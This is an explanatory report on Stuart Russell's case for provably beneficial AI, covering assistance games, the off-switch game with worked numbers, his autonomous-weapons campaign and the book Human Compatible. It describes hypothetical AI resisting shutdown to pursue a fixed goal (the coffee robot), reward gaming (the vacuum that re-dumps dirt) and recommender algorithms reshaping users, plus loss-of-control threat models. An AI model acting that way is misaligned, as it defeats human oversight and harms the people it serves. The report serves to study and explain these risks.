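# How the case for provably beneficial AI reached the public, the classroom and lawmakers, and how little of its technical programme was adopted

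## The criticism of fixed objectives and the design proposed in its place

Stuart Russell is an English-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's best-selling textbook. Since about 2013 he has argued that the field is wrong to give machines fixed objectives and build them to pursue those objectives as well as they can. His reason is that people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly, and an error or omission can do more damage the more capable the machine is. He proposes instead a machine that tries to do what people want but remains uncertain what that is, and so asks them, watches what they do, and lets them switch it off. He calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI.

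That argument contains a criticism (fixed objectives are dangerous), a design (machines that are uncertain about what people want) and a warning (humanity could lose control of its machines). People can accept some of these without the others. A legislator can take up the warning without any view on how to build a machine, and an engineer can accept the criticism but think the design hopeless. Russell has presented the argument to general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), to students in the textbook's fourth edition (2020), and to lawmakers and diplomats, including the United States Senate in 2023 and United Nations bodies.

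The warning came before the design. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had become convinced that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He first tried out the case in public that November, on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. One technical ingredient of the design already existed. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward they appear to be pursuing, in 1998, and had worked out algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

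In 2016 Russell led a group of academics in founding the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, recommended about $5.6 million for the center's first five years. That June, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, posted a paper that formulated the proposed design mathematically. In November they posted another, on off switches, which appeared at a major AI conference in 2017.

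### The standard model

Russell calls the practice he objects to the standard model: people give a machine a fully specified objective, and the machine treats it as fixed and optimises it. A route-finding program, for example, takes a map, a destination and a number for each stretch of road, such as its travel time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, a technique behind many game-playing programs, the machine learns by trial and error, but a person still supplies the objective. This consists of a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The machine learns whatever behaviour brings in the largest expected total.

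Other fields also work with fixed objectives. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. These disciplines study how to reach an objective much more than where the objective should come from.

Russell traces the problem to the definition of intelligence used in AI. *How to make AI that works, for us*, a version of his argument for general readers in Science Focus, explains that people count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. It works for people because their objectives are their own, but machines have none, so someone had to supply them. A machine that is intelligent in this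 sense is good at achieving whatever objectives its designers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted.

"Standard model" is a slightly odd label, because hardly anyone in AI would defend the fixed objective as a doctrine. It describes an assumption in the algorithms, nearly all of which take some specification of the goal as an input because that is how people do AI research. The criticism still applies, since a habit can end up in a product as easily as a doctrine can. Russell does not think the habit is always wrong. The rules of chess or Go define exactly what winning is, and he treats the standard model as a special case that remains sound wherever people really can state what they want for everything the machine can affect.

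### King Midas and the vacuum cleaner

In the King Midas problem, a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given, but the objective was wrong. The name comes from the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a household example from the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Suppose designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under this seemingly reasonable reward is to clean up some dirt, dump it back on the floor, clean it up again, and keep repeating this. The robot scores extremely well without malfunctioning, but the floor does not stay clean.

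A cheap vacuum cleaner that bumps around the room in a fixed pattern would never discover the dumping policy. It leaves the floor just as clean with the wrong objective as with the right one, so nobody notices the mistake. The mistake matters once a machine searches widely enough to find that policy. Good behaviour from weak machines is therefore poor evidence that their objectives were right.

The harm a badly chosen objective can do depends on what the machine can affect as well as on its skill. A Go program can only place stones, so at worst it will play Go strangely. Russell worries about machines that act in the world. If such a machine's objective omits most of what people care about, the machine could damage any of the things omitted.

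The owner of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner can turn it off and rewrite its reward, but that may not work with a capable enough machine. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained why in 2008. A machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, so staying on is useful for almost any objective. The standard example is a robot sent for coffee. Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that death is not bad in itself to such a robot, but it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead. The robot needs no malice, consciousness or survival instinct to resist being turned off. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and block interference in advance, because both raise its odds of success.

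Russell's favourite present-day example is social media. The algorithms that choose what people see typically maximise click-through, the rate at which users click on what they are shown. An algorithm can raise that rate by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the algorithms will learn to do the second, and that this "may be contributing" to polarisation. The mechanism follows readily enough from the objective, but the essay's only evidence that it operates at scale is a magazine article that Russell co-wrote. The example therefore works better as an explanation of the King Midas problem than as proof that one is already happening.

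### Three principles, and why doubt alone is not enough

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles in response to the criticism. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are. Everything it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and behaviour includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and doing nothing. Russell intends the principles as guidance for the people who design the machine, not as commandments to be typed into it. The earlier essay on provably beneficial AI used human "values" where the book has "preferences", but the structure was the same.

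The second principle, which this report calls objective uncertainty, is the unusual one. The machine holds a probability distribution over what people want instead of one fixed goal. By the 1980s, AI researchers had accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions. But they mostly still assumed that it knew the objective perfectly, even in problems such as recommending a medical treatment, where nobody can say at the outset what the patient, the family and the insurer each want.

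There was a respectable mathematical excuse for ignoring uncertainty about the objective. If a machine is unsure which of several reward functions is correct, and will never learn more about which it is, its best policy is the one it would follow if it knew for certain that the reward was their average. The designer might as well specify the average from the start.

Averaging over uncertainty about preferences is no longer adequate once the machine can receive new evidence. If a person might say "no, not that one", waiting for the answer can lead to a better choice, but a machine that has already averaged its uncertainty away does not account for the benefit of waiting. The third principle therefore has to accompany the second. For Russell, the main difference between the standard model and his own is that in his, information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is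 running.

### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning seems able to supply that information, but it has two flaws. In this method, a machine watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it. The first flaw is that the machine adopts the reward function as its own, so a robot that sees someone's strong desire for coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

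The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person goes about her business efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. To allow for this, the model must include two players who act with each other in mind.

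Russell now calls the result an assistance game. It first appeared as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by the following components:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- *Θ*, the possible values of a preference parameter *θ*, which only the human observes;
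- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and *θ*, and which both players receive in full;
- *P*₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and *θ*;
- *γ*, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of *θ* from *P*₀. Only the human sees *θ*. On each turn, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot starts with *P*₀ as its prior, its belief before any evidence, and revises that belief as it watches the human act. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found it strange that both players should know the distribution from which the human's preferences are drawn, and suggested treating *P*₀ simply as the robot's prior. That is the natural reading when the "human" is a real person.

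When Russell says that the human knows *θ*, he means it in the sense that English speakers know the difference between "cat" and "cut". They get it right consistently without being able to write down the acoustic rule. Similarly, the human can't write down *θ*, so she can't program it into the machine.

CIRL's basic idea had a forerunner in a model by Fern and colleagues (2014). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Russell, credits both with the first mathematical models of AI assistance. The 2014 model treats the person as part of the robot's environment, while CIRL makes her a player alongside the robot, which gives her a reason to teach it.

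A small example shows what the second player adds. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human's reward is *θ* for each paperclip and 1 − *θ* for each staple, and the robot initially treats every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell priced the items with *θ* at 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

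Left to herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only $1.00. A robot that took this as an ordinary expert demonstration would conclude that she prefers staples, without knowing by how much, and would make 90 of them, worth $45.90 to her, for a total of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that she barely cares which it makes, and it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She gives up two cents on her own move and gains about four dollars overall. The human's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, without a separate rule for either.

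Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies for such a game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about *θ*. In the worst case, the reduced problem is exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, but they still call it potentially "very challenging".

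### The off switch, with numbers

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". If Omohundro's argument is right, a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to prevent this. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

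Their game is an assistance game reduced to one decision. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, but it does not know *U*, the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which yields 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

*Human Compatible* gives the example, reproduced in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. Given what the robot knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and +60.

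If it books at once, the expected value is the midpoint of that range, 10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0, so with only those two options it books. If it asks first, she agrees when the value is positive, which has a 60% chance. Those values run from 0 to 60 and average 30. In the other 40% of cases she refuses, and the value is 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once.

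The extra 8 comes from asking first, which keeps all the good outcomes and replaces every bad one with zero. Booking at once has a 40% chance of a bad result, and the bad results average −20, so they lower the expected value by 0.4 × 20 = 8. The expected value of asking is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Neth also works through a case where the value lies between −10 and +90, so the robot is 90% sure she will like the hotel. The last row below adds the case of a robot that is certain.

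| The robot's belief about *U* | Book at once | Switch off | Ask and wait | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform, −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Certain that *U* = 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human permits the action exactly when it is good for her, asking is never worse for the robot than either alternative. If the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad, asking is strictly better. Her decision whether to switch the robot off gives it information about *U*, and they compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can act on it.

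That comparison also explains why the robot must treat its owner as someone making a choice. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth 5, half as much as booking, so the robot would do better to book without asking. A press of the switch that has nothing to do with *U* is like a lightning strike, and a robot pursuing her interests has good reason to guard against it. The robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about *U* and expects her to know better.

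The certain robot in the last row is the standard model's machine. If its owner is perfectly rational, it is indifferent between asking her and acting. If she might refuse by mistake, asking is worse than acting, and the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. In earlier work on the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off, but at best the machine became indifferent. The new result was that a machine's own objective could give it a positive incentive to accept being switched off, and this remains the strongest argument for the design.

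### What "provably" covers

Russell calls a robot provably beneficial if one can show that the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available than without it, whatever her actual reward function is. The essay that introduced the phrase claims only a template for simple cases, under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

The word "provably" can suggest a stronger guarantee than the off-switch theorem gives. Chip makers routinely verify a circuit design before production, and their proof applies to the design they will manufacture. The off-switch theorem is about a model with two players and one decision, so its guarantee applies to a robot only if the robot actually solves this game and the assumptions hold where it operates.

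The theorem's main assumption about the human is that she is rational, in the narrow sense that she lets the action proceed exactly when it benefits her. So she has to understand the proposal and know what she wants. The robot's real aim has to be her utility. Neth points out that the robot must also maximise expected utility, be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, and read her answer correctly. The theorem also assumes that asking has no downside and that there is only one person to ask. Its conclusion can fail when some of these assumptions are false, as Neth argues and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves show for people who make mistakes.

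The robot's prior has to give some probability to the owner's true preferences. In the off-switch game, the prior determines whether the robot asks its owner before acting. Once it has asked, a rational owner cannot end up below zero, whatever the robot believed beforehand. But a robot that took the hotel to be worth somewhere between 0 and 60 would value asking and booking equally, at 30, so its objective would give it no reason to consult an owner who in fact hated the place. More depends on the prior in larger games, where the human cannot veto every step. Russell writes that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. Support means the range of preferences to which the robot gives any probability, and bias is how far its probabilities lean away from the truth. To make the support wide enough,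 Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* to give every logically possible preference some probability, however tiny.

In 2022 Russell wrote that researchers would have to rebuild search, game playing, planning, reinforcement learning and other areas of AI without assuming a fixed, known objective. He also expected the field to move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns the whole task from data, towards modular systems based on logic and probability. An explicit distribution over human preferences would have fitted easily into such systems. He was definite that researchers first had to agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, so that policy-makers would have something concrete to regulate.

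## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations and in parliaments, from 2015

Russell's first campaign aimed at governments was about weapons, and it began before he had published his design. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed him asking him to support a ban on "killer robots". In a 2022 essay Russell recalls that the request confused him, and that he suggested starting with a professional code for computer scientists that would forbid designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. He had already worked in arms control for more than a decade, on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

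The diplomacy took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have restricted mines and banned blinding lasers. They first discussed lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. Russell addressed their expert meeting in April 2015 and returned in November 2017, when a more formal group of governmental experts first met. He made much the same argument to a Dutch parliamentary committee in January 2019 and to a House of Lords committee in June 2023.

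### From a chess program to a weapon of mass destruction

Some delegations treated autonomy as a mysterious property that requires learning or even self-awareness. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, his text for the Dutch committee, Russell (2019) compares a weapon's autonomy to that of a chess program. People write the program, but it decides which piece to take in positions they have never seen. A weapon is autonomous in the same sense if an algorithm picks the targets from what the sensors detect after launch, without a person approving each one.

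If it defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough, a government can renounce them without giving anything up. Britain's definition covered only machines that understand "higher-level intent". Russell told the Lords that Britain was therefore denying itself only weapons that may never exist (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Russell then argued that the technology already existed. By 2015 engineers had demonstrated small agile aircraft, indoor mapping, the tracking of people on video and tactical decision-making in games. Arms-control campaigners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. He argued that a weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must almost never make a mistake, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough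 for an army. If an army sends three and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

A lethal machine that needs no pilot or crew can also be very small and cheap. Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He estimates that a shipping container could hold a million of them, and he told the Lords that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. A full container would then cost £6 million, much less than a modern fighter aircraft.

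The argument depends on how few people autonomous weapons need. An army that wanted to make a million attacks at once with remotely piloted drones would need a great many pilots. Autonomous weapons need no supervision once launched, so the number of attacks depends on how many weapons a person can afford. Russell told the Dutch committee that two or three operators could do what would otherwise take two or three million, and called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

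Russell concluded that small autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, and in some ways more tempting to use than nuclear ones. They leave buildings standing and create no radioactive crater. An attacker could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity, and could escalate from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. The weapons would also spread as rifles do. He accused their defenders of a "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only their own side will have them.

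This argument appealed to self-interest, which he thought more likely than morality to move the major powers. He cited biological weapons as a precedent. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would make the United States less safe.

Most of the argument is sound. If nobody has to supervise each weapon, the number that can be used no longer depends on manpower. The forecast of cheap swarms is much weaker, and Russell himself calls the container of a million a speculative scenario. A Swiss defence ministry prototype confirmed that such a small device could kill, but not that a million of them could navigate a defended city. Russell admitted to the Lords that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly the weapons had arrived. He attributed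 this partly to governments' caution about the laws of war and partly to the most talented researchers' refusal to work on them.

### What a treaty would control

In 2015 Russell thought inspection would be fairly easy. Wareham (2015), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, writes in *Report on Activities*, a record of the meeting, that he told delegates it should be possible to examine software or hardware and decide whether it allows meaningful human control. By 2023 he had given up on controlling software, telling the Lords that trying to contain its spread was probably futile and that a factory could reprogram its weapons as soon as the inspectors had left.

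He proposed instead to ban the physical weapons and prevent their mass production. Weapons designed for human pilots would need a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that nobody could make them autonomous by changing the code. Inspectors could also check that a country had enough piloting stations for its piloted weapons. A terrorist group might still convert a few civilian drones, but at that scale it would gain little from autonomy.

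Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, spoke in the same 2015 session and raised some of the same dangers. The New Atlantis (2015) reports that he wanted people involved as moral agents and as a "human fuse" in case a system went haywire. He also worried that rival systems would interact in unforeseen ways, since countries keep their algorithms secret. But he proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems rather than ban them. The reporter, a campaigner for a ban, asked whether such talks would end up legalising the weapons.

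Scharre's proposal is a reasonable answer to accidental war between two armies, since both have reason to avoid it. It does much less to address Russell's main worry, because a militia that buys ten thousand quadcopters on the black market will not have agreed to any rules. American and British delegations made another argument for the weapons, that automated targeting could be more precise and spare civilians. Russell replied that this assumes armies will use them as sparingly as they use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate.

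### A weapon that does what its owner wants

None of this depends on a machine being uncertain about its objective. Russell's swarm does harm by achieving exactly what its owner wanted, so it is not a King Midas problem, and making its objective more accurate would make the harm worse.

His proposed design would not help the victims either. If the swarm were uncertain about its commander's preferences and asked him before acting, as the robot in the off-switch game does, a commander who wanted every man in a city dead would say yes. A machine that gave weight to everyone's preferences, including the victims', might well refuse, so such a commander would not buy it.

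Both arguments involve human approval, which makes them look more alike than they are. In the off-switch game, approval gives the machine information about what the person wants. The weapons argument relies on people being slow and scarce, so that requiring a person to approve every strike limits the number of strikes. That limit would hold even if the person approved every strike without thinking, though the machine would learn nothing from such approval.

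Human Rights Watch originally worried that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. That worry was closer to Russell's work on machines that misjudge what people want, but he came to think that focusing on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake.

Russell connected weapons with the control of AI at least once in Geneva. The New Atlantis reports that in 2015 he told the diplomats to ask where the arms race would end, and whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", people should begin by arming it. In its opening statement, China cited warnings by Russell and Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI getting out of control. Russell (2015) also discussed autonomous weapons in *What if*, a World Economic Forum post, under the question of what happens if machine intelligence advances beyond its creators' control.

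Russell had no finished design to offer the diplomats in April 2015, because the first paper on assistance games was still more than a year away. He gave them the warning, as one more reason not to build the weapons. His remarks to the Dutch committee came well after that paper, but they do not mention uncertainty about objectives either.

### *Slaughterbots*

After the 2015 meeting, Russell decided that he could not win the argument with slides. An open letter that July called for a ban, and 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. He also blamed the press for illustrating every article with the robot from the *Terminator* films, which led readers to think the weapons were science fiction and the danger was a conscious machine that hated people.

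Russell responded with a film, *Slaughterbots*, which he made with a visual-effects company, using money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. In the film, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an admiring audience, and unknown attackers then use swarms of these quadcopters to kill members of Congress and university students. Russell appears at the end and warns that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (Common Dreams, 2017).

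Russell screened the film on 13 November 2017, at an event the campaign held alongside the governmental experts' meeting. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, gives its length as 7 minutes 47 seconds and calls it central to the press coverage of the talks. By the end of April 2018 it had been seen about 60 million times, according to Davey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Future of Life Institute, which had paid for the film, published that figure without explaining how the views were counted. In his essay, Russell says only "millions".

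The film does not seem to have changed governments' positions. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda called for a ban during the meeting, bringing the total to 22 states, but Brazil and Iraq did so on the day of the screening and had presumably decided beforehand. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed even politically binding measures.

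Russell concluded in 2022 that advocacy, public outreach and private talks among experts had "all yielded little progress so far". His 2015 presentation had made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British. Still, pictures from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in the press, and he told the Lords that the US Congressional Research Service had added the mass-destruction argument to its briefing on autonomous weapons.

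### The talks in November 2026

The convention's members held their latest five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, finishing in the early hours of the 21st. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had asked in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, but the conference did not agree to them.

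Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a large majority cannot force a treaty through. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

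Part of Russell's argument is now common in the debate, though he may not be its source. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports the UN human rights office's warning that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain weapons that target people. The Red Cross relies more on the difficulty of predicting what an autonomous weapon will do.

### What Russell took from the campaign

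Russell gained access to governments. By 2022 he had spoken several times at the United Nations, led a delegation of scientists to the White House and given hundreds of interviews. Because of the open letters, he could also tell the House of Lords that he spoke for many leaders of the AI community. This was true on weapons, but signing the letters did not show that these researchers also thought fixed objectives were a mistake.

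Russell also got used to proposing simple bans. In 2019 he had joined a group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons that considered a compromise ban on weapons below a certain size. It would have ruled out the swarms but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to push constantly against the limit, and he credited the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to their moral simplicity. In 2023 he proposed to the US Senate a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, the same rule he had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013.

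A ban of this kind limits what engineers may build but does not help them design a permitted machine that can work out what people want. Russell did not use his parliamentary appearances on weapons to explain how to do that. In the last question of the Lords session, Baroness Doocey told him that many people she spoke to saw AI as almost the end of the world, and asked whether its benefits outweighed its harms. He replied that people could pursue AI in a way that made them lose control of their own civilisation, and that no benefit could make up for that. He did not mention the assistance game, which was seven years old by then.

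## Human Compatible and the popular accounts that followed, 2019 to 2021

Viking published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in the United States on 8 October 2019. Russell had left his design out of his speeches about weapons, but in the book he explains it at length for readers who have never studied AI. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he wanted to "reorient the field of AI" so that researchers would give up the standard model. He also hoped other readers would stop thinking of AI as "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company" and see that fixed objectives were already doing damage.

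### How the book makes its case

Russell spends three chapters on what intelligence is, how AI works and where it might go. He then describes what could go wrong, and turns to his own proposal only after 170 pages. The page numbers in Russell's table of contents give this division, leaving out appendices and notes:

| Chapters | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Intelligence, AI and its likely progress | 102 |
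| 4 | Misuse of AI by people | 29 |
| 5–6 | Loss of control, and replies to those who dismiss it | 39 |
| 7–8 | The proposed design | 40 |
| 9 | Why people are hard to serve | 35 |
| 10 | Whether this solves the problem | 11 |

*Human Compatible* gives almost equal space to the loss of control and to Russell's proposed design, though the warning is much longer if it includes misuse. The difficulties that people pose get nearly as many pages as the design. Four appendices give technical background on search, logic, probability and learning, which any AI course would include, but they don't cover assistance games.

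The popular accounts use stories where the papers used mathematics. Many are about Robbie, a robot butler, and his owner Harriet, who asks him to buy food or book appointments. On the podcast, Russell gave the example of a passenger who tells her self-driving car to take her to the airport. On the way, the hospital rings to say that her child has been run over. A human driver would turn round because he knows she cares about more than reaching the airport, but a car built on the standard model would drive on because reaching the airport is its only objective.

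In another story, a robot is sent for coffee at a petrol station in the desert, 250 miles from the nearest town, and finds there is none. It should offer tea or a Coke rather than return ten days later with coffee from the town. Russell credits this way of reading requests to the philosopher Paul Grice, who pointed out that people often don't mean literally what they say, as when someone asks "Can you pass the salt?" On this reading, a request gives the machine information about what a person wants but does not define the machine's goal.

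These stories are easy to follow, but they support only part of the proposal. A robot could learn the custom of offering tea without holding any probability distribution over Harriet's preferences. So the stories show that a machine should understand requests in context, which hardly anyone would dispute, but they explain much less about why it should stay uncertain about its objective or how it would decide when to ask.

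Russell illustrates the danger with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species chooses to do. His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. Rohin Shah (2019), in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research on AI safety, also gives Russell's estimate of the economic benefit. If AI raised everyone to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, world output would rise nearly tenfold. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that increase is worth $13.5 quadrillion today. Russell thinks such a large incentive would make AI research very hard to stop, which leaves a choice between making the machines safe and losing control of them.

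### The usual reasons for not worrying

Chapter 6 of the book, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", collects reasons that well-known people have given for ignoring the risk. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a version of the chapter for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Russell dismisses some of them in a line each, including the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

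Russell spends longer on Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by this argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees either, yet people have still wiped out other species.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it. He adds that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison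 is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Others said that talk of risk ignores the benefits, such as safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell thinks this is backwards, because an accident can destroy the benefits too. In the two decades from 1991, for example, the world added nuclear power at about a tenth of the yearly rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious danger. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what might fail.

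Some people hoped to avoid the problem by building only narrow tools. On the podcast, Russell recalled that Yann LeCun, later the head of AI research at Facebook, had once worked on a program to read bank cheques. The program was extremely narrow, but the method LeCun invented for it, the convolutional neural network, went on to largely solve object recognition in images.

Russell wins most of these exchanges, partly because he is defending a modest claim, that machines may one day be smarter than people and that this might be worth worrying about. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that Russell does not assume a sudden leap in machine intelligence or swarms of tiny robots. But refuting bad reasons for dismissing a risk does not show how large the risk is. A reader can also accept every reply in the chapter without having heard of Russell's design,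 which he begins to describe on the next page.

Russell's request at this point was also modest. He ends the chapter with Alexander's joke that the sceptics and the believers in the debate hold the same position and differ only in which half they state first. Both think that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries and that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

### What Russell left unsolved

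Russell said on the podcast that the case of one machine and one person is "relatively straightforward to solve". The difficulties come from what people are like and from how many of them there are.

A machine that learns preferences from behaviour has to allow for human mistakes. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to infer from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. People are also short-sighted, weak-willed and emotional, and their earlier commitments nearly always limit the choices they are considering. Someone giving an interview is not at that moment choosing between talking and trading shares, so the fact that he keeps talking reveals little about what he thinks of the alternatives.

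The researcher Stuart Armstrong had argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences without some assumption about how rational the person is. For example, Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every chess game but been so bad at losing that he kept winning. Russell accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it makes the word "preference" meaningless. He assumes only that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it. If someone is offered a lump of coal or $1,000 and takes the money, he concludes that they prefer the money.

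This is a sensible place to start, and economists do something similar when they offer people simple choices. It helps much less with the decisions where a person would most want a machine's advice, such as whether to have an operation, because no option is obviously right.

Some preferences do not exist yet. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know whether he likes it. Preferences also change, so a machine has to decide whether to serve what Harriet wants now or what it predicts she will want later. If the machine is meant to satisfy her, changing her wishes may be easier than fulfilling them. Shah suggests that machines might learn which kinds of change people find acceptable, but this is still a research idea rather than a method.

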